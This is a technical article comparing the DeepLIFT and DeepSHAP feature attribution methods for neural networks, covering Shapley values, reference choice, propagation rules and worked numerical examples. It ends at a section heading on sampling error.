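# DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT compared: cost, theory and the quality of explanations

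## Feature attribution and the Shapley value

Feature attribution methods explain single outputs of machine-learning models. An attribution method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each feature of that input a number, its attribution, which represents the feature's contribution to one output. When the model is a neural network that labels photographs, the features are pixels and the output is usually the score of one label, such as "dog". People then draw the attributions as a heatmap, called an attribution map. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a network, and a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a predicted diagnosis.

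DeepLIFT (2016) and DeepSHAP (2017) are feature attribution methods for neural networks. DeepLIFT compares the input with a single reference input that represents "no information". The current form of DeepSHAP repeats that calculation for many references and averages the results, so using a hundred references takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as using one. However, the two methods received very similar quality scores on every dataset in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), which raised the suspicion that DeepSHAP might not be worth the extra computation.

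DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT give nearly the same kind of heatmap, but DeepSHAP takes many times more computation because it averages over references. In theory, this averaging brings its attributions closer to Shapley values, a division of credit from game theory with proven properties. Whether that justifies the extra computation depends first on what "contribution" means.

### Contribution relative to a reference

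A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results: f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d. The obvious attribution for feature i is its term in the sum, βᵢxᵢ. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this choice implicitly compares the input with one in which feature i equals zero. In their example, a model uses height, weight and gender. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, even though the man and the model are otherwise the same. Comparing the feature with its average μᵢ instead gives βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is the same under either coding.

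The gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, requires no reference, but it can miss a feature's effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a standard building block of neural networks that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives x no credit, although changing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

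They therefore define an attribution relative to a reference x′ as a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to the output, compared with x′. They justify the reference by noting that when people hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. An image classifier has no setting for an absent pixel, so the reference is used to represent absence. For object recognition they suggest an all-black image, for which most networks give a score near zero. A reference also makes it possible to define completeness, which attributions satisfy if they add up to the output for the input minus the output for the reference.

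Chen, Covert and colleagues note that a pixel cannot receive any credit if it already matches the reference. A black reference will therefore tend to give little credit to the fur of a black dog, even if the network relies on it. They doubt that any single image can represent the absence of information, which is the main argument for using many references.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley devised his value in the early 1950s for coalitional games. Such a game consists of d players and a function v that gives every subset S of the players a number, the amount that those players can achieve together. The players might be the employees of a company and v(S) the profit on a day when only the employees in S come to work. The Shapley value of player i is a weighted average of what i adds to each group of the others:

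φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. An equivalent definition explains the weights. If the players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each is credited with the change in v when they enter, a player's Shapley value is their average credit over all d! orders. The weight of S is the probability that exactly the players in S have entered before i.

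A small game with three features shows how this works. Let v(S) be 1 if feature 1 or feature 2 is present (both together still give 1), plus 0.4 if feature 3 is present. The full set then has the value 1.4 and the empty set the value 0. There are six orders:

| Order of entry | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 | Credit to feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
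| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Simpler methods go wrong on the same game. If we remove each feature in turn from the full set and record the drop, features 1 and 2 each score 0, because the other provides the same contribution, and the attributions add up to 0.4 instead of 1.4. If we instead add each feature on its own to the empty set and record the gain, features 1 and 2 each score 1 and the total is 2.4. Such redundancy is common in images, where many neighbouring pixels carry the same evidence.

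The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms for every game. Efficiency requires the players' shares to add up to the value of the full set of players minus the value of the empty set. In feature attribution, this property is called completeness. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group. The dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a player who never changes the value. Additivity requires that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in those two.

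In the three-feature game, the axioms give the Shapley values without any averaging. The game is the sum of an "either 1 or 2" part worth 1 and a "feature 3" part worth 0.4. In the first part, feature 3 is a dummy and the other two are symmetric, so by efficiency they get 0.5 each. In the second part, features 1 and 2 are dummies, so feature 3 gets 0.4. Additivity then gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The general proof of uniqueness is longer. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built on a uniqueness result of this type in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they proposed Shapley values as the common standard for a class of attribution methods.

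### Explaining the model or explaining the data

To treat a trained model as a game, we have to define v(S) when only the features in S are present, but the model needs a value for every feature. Features in S keep their values from the input, and the others have to be replaced. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list several ways to do this from earlier work and show that they lead to very different attributions.

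Three ways of filling in the missing values matter here. The first takes them from a single reference. The second draws them from a set of references, regardless of the present features' values, and averages the outputs, which gives marginal Shapley values. The third draws only values that plausibly go together with the present features, which gives conditional Shapley values. Unlike the conditional version, the marginal version may pair a tall adult's height with a toddler's weight.

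Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values as a choice of what to explain. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey, and left out body mass index (BMI). The marginal Shapley values for BMI were zero, as expected for a feature the model doesn't use. The conditional values were not zero, because BMI is correlated with features the model does use, such as waist circumference. That is an odd account of how the model works, but it could be useful to someone who suspects that a model relies on a sensitive attribute through correlated features.

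Of two further experiments in the same work, one favoured marginal Shapley values and the other favoured conditional ones. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and each applicant could improve the prediction by setting up to ten features to their averages, in order of attribution. The predicted risk fell much faster when marginal values set the order. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is exactly the amount by which the output falls when feature i is set to its average. The second experiment used real gene-expression data and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes from a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. This experiment used the model only as a means of learning about biology.

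DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP both aim to explain the model rather than the data. DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values for a single reference, and DeepSHAP approximates marginal Shapley values. However, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one and does not consider the marginal version. The marginal version seems better for finding out which pixels a given network used, but it evaluates the network on patchwork images unlike anything in its training data.

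### Why practical methods approximate

The formula requires the value of every subset, and d features have 2^d subsets. Three features need 8 evaluations of the model, and twenty need about a million. MNIST's images of handwritten digits are among the smallest in common use, yet their 784 pixels have roughly 10^236 subsets. An efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist, because computing Shapley values is NP-hard in the general case. Exact shortcuts exist for linear models and decision trees, but every practical method for an ordinary deep network on images is an approximation.

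Sampling random orders helps, but it still takes many runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that a single order for an image of 100 × 100 pixels takes 10,000 runs, and one order gives a very poor estimate of an average. When Chen, Covert and colleagues compared sampling estimators, the largest of their three datasets had 280 features.

Perturbation methods change the input many times and use only the model's outputs to compute attributions. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides an image into patches, replaces random selections of them with the average of their surroundings, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of patches left intact. The coefficients are the attributions. LIME chooses its sample weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights for which the same regression returns Shapley values, and called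 the result KernelSHAP. For the three-feature game, their formula gives each subset of one or two features the same weight, and the regression, with the attributions constrained to sum to 1.4, returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. With many features, KernelSHAP can only use a sample of the subsets, so its attributions vary from run to run, though less as the sample grows. Both methods work for any type of model, but they either need many evaluations or produce a coarse map made of patches.

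Propagation methods use the internal structure of a neural network, which computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer combines the values of units in the layer below. A propagation method runs the network forwards, then distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, write each backward step as a matrix that converts the attributions of one layer into those of the layer below. The methods in this family, including DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, differ in how they fill in the matrices. A propagation method needs a few passes (runs forwards or backwards through the network), however many pixels the image has. DeepSHAP multiplies the number of passes by the number of references.

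Propagation does not guarantee the right value, because rules that divide credit correctly within one layer may not do so for the whole network. Chen, Covert and colleagues therefore class DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased but free of random variation. For fixed references, both methods return the same attributions every time, so repeating the calculation does not reduce the error. Using more references changes what the method estimates, from Shapley values for one reference to marginal Shapley values, but does not correct the propagation rules.

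### Judging an explanation without a ground truth

The most important quality of an attribution is faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model used. Readers can check this against the coefficients of a linear model, but nobody knows the correct attributions for a real neural network. The methods also disagree with one another. Deng and colleagues show nine visibly different attribution maps for one photograph of a bird.

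Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test of attributions that could separate the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method. One test is to alter the pixels with the highest attributions and see whether the score drops. They object that it may drop only because the altered image is so unlike the training images. Another test is to check whether the attributions fall inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, but a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, so correct attributions can fall outside the box.

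One way to justify an attribution method is to state the properties, or axioms, that any good attribution should have and prove which methods have them. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that a sufficiently strong set of axioms leaves only one method. Such proofs need no test images, but they do need agreement on the axioms, and people can disagree even about simple functions. For min(x₁, x₂), with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the Shapley value splits the output of 1 equally between the two features. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input, gives all of it to x₁, the feature with the smaller value. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring either is somewhat subjective.

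The other response is to keep the empirical tests despite their faults and turn them into faithfulness scores, which usually measure how the output changes as features are masked (replaced with a neutral value). Scores can compare two methods on thousands of images, and they apply to approximations like DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, whose attributions need not have all the properties proved for exact Shapley values. But Deng and colleagues report that researchers in the field accept none of these tests as objective and that different tests often lead to different conclusions, so judgments of DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT may depend on the score used.

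## How DeepLIFT assigns contributions in one backward pass

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) computes the attributions of all pixels in a single backward pass, as a gradient calculation does, but it uses differences from a reference instead of gradients. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje developed it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) because gradients can vanish even where a feature matters, and can jump when the input barely changes.

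The gradient is zero wherever the output has levelled off, as in the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The same happens in the two-input function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 0 when a and b are both 0 and stays at 1 once a + b reaches 1. At a = b = 1 both gradients are zero, even though increasing the two inputs from 0 to 1 raised the output from 0 to 1.

The gradient of the unit ReLU(x − 10) jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 10. Gradient times input, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, therefore gives x an attribution of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, where the output is only 0.01. It assigns the remaining −10 to the unit's bias, the constant added to its weighted inputs.

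### Reference activations and multipliers

DeepLIFT starts with two forward passes, one on the reference and one on the explained input. Each unit t then has a reference activation t⁰ and an actual activation t, with the difference Δt = t − t⁰. DeepLIFT divides Δt among the units xᵢ that determine t, so that their contributions C add up:

Σᵢ C(xᵢ → t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. When t is the network's output and the xᵢ are the pixels, it is completeness.

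For the backward pass, DeepLIFT expresses each contribution as a multiplier, the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a gradient, except that it covers the whole step from the reference to the input and not an infinitesimal one. If pixels xᵢ feed into hidden units yⱼ, which feed into an output z, the multipliers combine by a chain rule:

m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) · m(yⱼ → z)

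If the contributions add up within every layer, this rule makes them add up for the whole network. It has the same form as the chain rule for gradients, so one backward pass computes the multipliers for all pixels. Multiplying each pixel's multiplier by its difference Δxᵢ gives that pixel's attribution.

The method needs multipliers for each type of layer. Fully connected and convolutional layers compute weighted sums, y = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. The bias b cancels in the difference, so it gets no contribution and Δy = Σ wᵢΔxᵢ. The linear rule therefore gives xᵢ the contribution wᵢΔxᵢ and the multiplier wᵢ.

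A nonlinear unit such as ReLU has a single input, so that input must receive all of Δy. The Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the ratio of the two differences:

m(x → y) = Δy / Δx = (f(x) − f(x⁰)) / (x − x⁰)

When Δx is close to zero, the gradient takes the place of the ratio to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

Rescale solves both of the problems above. In 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, −1/−2 = 0.5, so a and b receive 0.5 each. These are also the Shapley values, because on these inputs the network is the "either 1 or 2" game of the previous section. For ReLU(x − 10) with the reference 0, the attribution at x = 10.01 is 0.01, which equals the rise in the output.

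Users also have to choose which output to explain. Classifiers usually end with a function that converts scores into probabilities, and completeness then limits the total contribution. For example, a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂ rises from 0.5 at the reference (0, 0) towards 1. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, x₁ receives a contribution of 0.5. If both are 100, each receives only 0.25, although x₁ adds as much to the sum as before. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the score before the final function. With several classes, they also subtract a pixel's average contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class, because a pixel that raises every score equally does not change the probabilities.

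DeepLIFT users choose the reference based on their knowledge of the data. The DeepLIFT paper uses a black image for white digits on a black background, and the average frequency of each letter for DNA. It also tests averaging the results over several references made by shuffling each DNA sequence, much as DeepSHAP averages over a reference set.

### Rescale, RevealCancel and the minimum of two numbers

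Rescale can still divide credit badly when one input cancels another. A network can compute the minimum of two numbers as

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

With the reference (0, 0) and the input a = 3, b = 1, the output rises from 0 to 1. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 1. Input a contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. Input b contributes nothing directly and 1 through the ReLU. Rescale thus assigns 0 to a and 1 to b, even though the minimum would be 0 if a were 0.

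The RevealCancel rule, which Shrikumar and colleagues added in 2017, separates the positive and negative parts of a unit's input difference, Δx⁺ and Δx⁻. It measures what each part adds when it comes first and when it comes second, and averages the two:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The two parts have separate multipliers, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In the example, a supplies Δx⁺ = 3 and b supplies Δx⁻ = −1:

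Δy⁺ = ½ (3 − 0) + ½ (2 − 0) = 2.5

Δy⁻ = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (2 − 3) = −0.5

The network subtracts the ReLU's output, so a receives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and b receives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The Shapley value gave the same equal split for the minimum in the previous section.

RevealCancel computes the Shapley values of a game with two players, the positive part and the negative part. Within each part, it divides credit in proportion to the weighted inputs. For ReLU(a + b − 2) with the reference (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the output is 1 and both inputs belong to the positive part. RevealCancel gives ⅔ to a and ⅓ to b, whereas the Shapley values are 0.5 each, because neither input alone raises the output above 0. RevealCancel therefore only approximates the Shapley values of the individual inputs, though more closely than the Rescale rule for units with opposing inputs.

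Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe DeepSHAP as an extension of Rescale that is exact for linear and ReLU layers with one fixed reference. The claim of exactness is wrong because the network for min(a, b) has only linear and ReLU layers, yet Rescale assigns contributions of (0, 1), which differ from the Shapley values.

Most people nevertheless use the Rescale rule. The 2016 preprint of DeepLIFT, which Lundberg and Lee cited when they connected DeepLIFT to Shapley values, did not treat positive and negative contributions separately. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, make Rescale the default in their R package and offer RevealCancel as an option. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, the main comparison of DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on images, also uses Rescale, so its results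 do not show how DeepSHAP would compare with the more careful RevealCancel rule.

### The original experiments

The evidence for the first version was thin. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) showed heatmaps for a few small photographs, which readers could only judge by eye. They also trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained two patterns together. In the sequence they displayed, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, while gradient times input missed one.

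In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST, using a convolutional network with 99.2% test accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing pixels, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. For each pixel, they subtracted its attribution for the target digit from its attribution for the original digit. They erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image), and measured how far the network's output shifted from the original digit towards the target. Across 1,000 images, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other propagation methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests that vanishing and jumping gradients are rare on these digits.

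Using Rescale instead of RevealCancel in various layers made the results worse. DeepLIFT's advantage on MNIST therefore comes from RevealCancel, which later studies mostly did not use. The task also suits methods with a black reference, because erasing a pixel makes it black, but this cannot explain DeepLIFT's lead over integrated gradients, which used the same reference.

Shrikumar and colleagues built the data for the DNA experiment themselves, so they knew the correct answer. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of each of two motifs, short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind. The sequences were split equally among those with both motifs, only GATA1, only TAL1 and neither. One network learned three tasks: detecting GATA1, detecting TAL1 and detecting both together. For each sequence, the researchers took the five best matches to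 each motif and added up the attributions within each match. A good method should give TAL1 matches a high score when the task is to detect TAL1 or both motifs, and a low score when the task is to detect GATA1.

As the ReLU(x − 10) example predicts, gradient times input gave scores that jumped once a match passed a certain strength and hardly distinguished stronger matches. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, credited TAL1 when the task was to detect GATA1. On the task of detecting both motifs, gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less, but DeepLIFT with RevealCancel never did. These low scores are the error from the min(a, b) example appearing in a trained network, since a detector for both motifs behaves much like the minimum of two signals.

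Applying RevealCancel to every layer of the DNA network produced noisier attributions than using Rescale for the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel for only the fully connected layer. Shrikumar and colleagues think that a convolutional unit that stays at zero has often received only noise. Rescale then passes nothing back, but RevealCancel may assign a contribution to the positive part of the noise because it could have activated the unit on its own.

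### When DeepLIFT coincides with other methods

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proved that DeepLIFT with Rescale is an ordinary gradient calculation with a different slope at each nonlinear unit. The same holds for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method that passes the output score back in proportion to each unit's weighted inputs. In the table, z is the input to a nonlinear unit and f is the unit's function.

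| Method | Slope at each nonlinear unit | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | f′(z) | multiply by x |
| LRP (ε-rule) | f(z) / z | multiply by x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | multiply by x − x⁰ |
| Integrated gradients | f′(z), with the network's gradient averaged over the path from x⁰ to x | multiply by x − x⁰ |

The table shows when the methods agree. In a linear model, all four give the same attributions for a zero reference. For ReLU units, f(z)/z equals the gradient, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, so LRP equals gradient times input. If the network has no biases, every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0 and the reference is zero, then all reference activations are zero and DeepLIFT equals LRP. Gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT are therefore the same in a ReLU network without biases. Integrated gradients also gives the same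 attributions, because scaling the input up or down does not switch any unit on or off, so the gradient stays constant along the path. Koenen and Wright leave out the condition on biases when they restate the result. The condition matters because trained networks usually have biases, and Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) credit the biases for DeepLIFT's better results than LRP's.

DeepLIFT is closer to integrated gradients than the table suggests. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale gives the same attributions as integrated gradients within any single layer, and *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves it again in a wider framework. The attributions match because a unit's average slope between two points is exactly Δy/Δx. The two methods therefore agree for any network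 with one hidden layer and a linear output. They can differ only when nonlinear units follow one another, because the average of a product of slopes is generally not the product of their averages.

Ancona and colleagues found that the difference between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients is usually small. In their tests on digits, photographs and film reviews, the two methods' results were highly correlated, except on a recurrent network, which reads text word by word. They recommend DeepLIFT as a fast approximation to integrated gradients, which typically takes 20 to 300 steps along the path, according to Sarpong and Commey. Sarpong and Commey claim that the two methods are equivalent only as the difference between input and reference becomes small. That condition is of little use in practice because a photograph is very different from a black image.

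### Equal functions, unequal attributions

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT lacks implementation invariance, which requires networks that give the same output for every input to have the same attributions. They argue that credit for an output should not depend on how a network computes it. Gradients have this property, but DeepLIFT's finite differences do not, because they do not obey a true chain rule.

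Two tiny networks make the failure concrete:

F(a, b) = ReLU(a − 1 − b)

G(a, b) = ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − b)

If a and b are never negative, as with pixel brightness, F and G always have the same output. This output rises from 0 at the reference (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). In F, the ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5 and the attributions are (1.5, −0.5). In G, the inner ReLU has a multiplier of ⅔ and the outer ReLU has a multiplier of 1, so the attributions are (2, −1). For both networks, the Shapley values and the integrated gradients are (1.5, −0.5).

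The error comes from G's outer ReLU. As the input moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the outer ReLU's input first falls below zero and becomes positive only halfway along. Rescale uses only the endpoints, between which the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so it treats the unit as active throughout. RevealCancel happens to return (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but its results depend on which inputs each unit combines, so they need not agree in other cases.

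Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT with Rescale as implementation-invariant, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* follows Sundararajan and colleagues in saying that it is not, and adds that SHAP is. F and G show that Rescale is not invariant. Exact Shapley values are invariant because they depend only on the network's outputs, but DeepSHAP has the same problem as DeepLIFT because it shares its propagation rules.

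The effect can be large for LRP. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an image classifier whose output does not depend on some parts of the image. Adding units whose effects cancel leaves the output unchanged, but one LRP rule then moves nearly all attributions to those irrelevant parts. Unlike DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, that LRP rule passes credit only to positive contributions, so the example illustrates how a propagation rule can fail but does not show how often DeepLIFT fails.

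The same weakness affects redundant features. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as a + ReLU(b − a) or as b + ReLU(a − b). Suppose a and b are copies of one measurement, both equal to 1, and the reference is (0, 0). The ReLU's input is 0 at both points, so Rescale uses the gradient at zero, which software usually sets to 0. The contributions of a and b are then (1, 0) with the first formula and (0, 1) with the second, although the copies are interchangeable and their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

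In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) make consistency under redundancy one of four requirements for reliable explanations. In their example, recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor seems important. They criticize SHAP and gradient-based methods, and their criterion is stricter than treating copies equally. They drop one copy's attribution and compare the rest with an explanation that merges the copies into one feature. An equal split also seems to fail, since the remaining copy has 0.5 where the merged feature would have 1.

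### Layers that break completeness

DeepLIFT guarantees completeness only if every layer has a rule that preserves it. The best-known problem is units that multiply two computed values. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At the input (3, 2), with the reference (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 4. If we apply Rescale to the two ReLUs and the ordinary gradient to the product, each input receives 4, so the attributions add up to 8 instead of 4.

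Gated recurrent networks contain many such products because their gates multiply one signal by another to control what passes through. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave meaningless results on these networks and advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on them. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) repeats the warning and notes that integrated gradients still gave reasonable scores.

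The failure on products depends on the implementation, because a suitable rule can fix it. The 2016 preprint gives the first factor the multiplier x₂⁰ + ½Δx₂ and the second factor x₁⁰ + ½Δx₁. Each input in the example then receives 2, which restores the total of 4. This rule averages over the two orders in which the factors can change, so it returns the Shapley values of the product.

Max pooling, a layer in many image classifiers that keeps only the largest value in each small region, causes a different problem. If a region holds the values (2, 0) for the input and (2, 5) for the reference, the maximum falls from 5 to 2, but the unit that holds the maximum for the input has the value 2 in both cases. The rule in the 2016 preprint would divide −3 by zero, and the ordinary gradient would assign no contribution. Koenen and Wright offer the option to treat the layer as an average during the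 backward pass, and Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) list the maximum among their open problems.

Sarpong and Commey's conditions for relating DeepLIFT to integrated gradients also exclude attention layers, concatenation and skip connections. The linear rule handles skip connections exactly, because they add an earlier layer's values to a later layer's. Attention is harder because it multiplies computed values, which requires a rule for products.

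Users can detect a missing or unsuitable rule by checking whether the sum of the attributions equals the change in output, and the plots in Koenen and Wright's package show both numbers. The two can match even when the credit went to the wrong features.

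## How DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over many references

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against each reference in a set, usually drawn from the training data, and averages the attributions. With one reference, it is the same calculation as DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule. Shrikumar and colleagues had averaged over references only as a practical measure, whereas the averaging in DeepSHAP is derived from the Shapley value.

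The meaning of the name DeepSHAP has changed since Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in a short passage in 2017. In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) find that passage too informal to show exactly how DeepSHAP differed from DeepLIFT. They read it as running DeepLIFT once, with the average of all references as the reference. For photographs, this average would be a blurry, greyish image.

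The correction first appeared in a 2019 workshop paper, *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, in which Chen, Lundberg and Lee argued for averaging the attributions instead of the references. They kept the name DeepSHAP for the corrected method, but the 2022 article uses "DeepSHAP" for the 2017 version and "G-DeepSHAP" (Generalized DeepSHAP) for the corrected one. The survey by Chen, Covert and colleagues uses "DeepSHAP" for the corrected version, which is now the usual meaning.

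### Why the attributions have to be averaged

For a linear model, averaging the references first gives the same result as averaging the attributions afterwards, namely βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ). For a nonlinear model, one method can give a feature zero attribution while the other does not. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Suppose the input is 1 and the two references are −1 and 1. The output is 1 in all three cases, so DeepLIFT gives x an attribution of 0 against either reference. But the average of the references is 0, where the output is 0, and against that reference x receives an attribution of 1.

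But the average may be unlike any real input. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a gender variable whose average is half female and half male, a value that no row of the data contains.

The general argument starts from the marginal Shapley value. Let r₁, …, rₙ be the references, and let vₖ(S) be the network's output when the features in S come from the explained input and all others from rₖ. The marginal game averages these outputs:

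v(S) = (1/n) Σₖ vₖ(S)

What feature i adds to a group S is then also an average over the references:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = (1/n) Σₖ [ vₖ(S ∪ {i}) − vₖ(S) ]

The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these additions over all groups S. The weights depend only on the size of S and the number of features, so they are the same for every reference, and we can move the average outside the sum:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n) Σₖ φᵢ(vₖ)

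The marginal Shapley value of a feature is therefore the mean of its single-reference Shapley values. This holds exactly, for any model and any number of references. It requires the same references for every group S, which is possible in the marginal version because the replacements don't depend on the values of the present features. Conditional Shapley values require different replacements for each group. According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee aimed for conditional values in 2017 but in effect calculated marginal ones, because conditional values are hard to estimate.

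DeepSHAP replaces each exact value φᵢ(vₖ) with DeepLIFT's attribution aᵢ(x, rₖ), which takes one run to compute:

DeepSHAPᵢ(x) = (1/n) Σₖ aᵢ(x, rₖ)

The proof covers the averaging but not this replacement. If DeepLIFT gives a feature the wrong attribution for one reference, that error has a weight of 1/n in the mean. Completeness holds in a modified form, in which the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the references.

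### A worked example with two references

The function f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) is simple enough to work through by hand. The input is (1, 1), which gives an output of 2, and the references are (0, 0) and (1, 0).

With (0, 0) as the reference, the sum inside the ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2. The Rescale multiplier is ⅔, so x₁ receives 2 × ⅔ = 1.33 and x₂ receives 0.67. The exact Shapley values also depend on the outputs with one feature present, which are 1 for x₁ alone and 0 for x₂ alone. Feature x₁ raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5, which leaves 0.5 for x₂.

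With (1, 0) as the reference, x₁ equals its reference value, so its attribution is zero. The output rises from 1 at the reference to 2 at the input, and both methods attribute the whole increase to x₂.

| Reference | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Exact Shapley values | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.33, 0.67) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Mean of the two rows above | (0.67, 0.83) | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 |
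| Averaged reference (0.5, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |

The third row shows DeepSHAP's attributions, (0.67, 0.83), and the marginal Shapley values that they approximate, (0.75, 0.75). The last row is for the 2017 version, where Rescale makes no error but the attributions explain the wrong quantity. The output at (0.5, 0) is 0, whereas the average output at the two references is 0.5, so the attributions add up to 2 instead of 1.5.

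In this single-ReLU example, changing the reference moves the attributions more than the approximation error does. The attribution of x₁ falls from 1.33 to 0 when (1, 0) replaces (0, 0) as the reference, while Rescale is never off by more than 0.17. The example doesn't show how large either effect is in an image classifier, where errors can build up over many layers. Small errors can also affect a ranking. DeepSHAP ranks x₂ above x₁ here, although their exact marginal Shapley values are equal.

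### Sampling error and the bias of the rules

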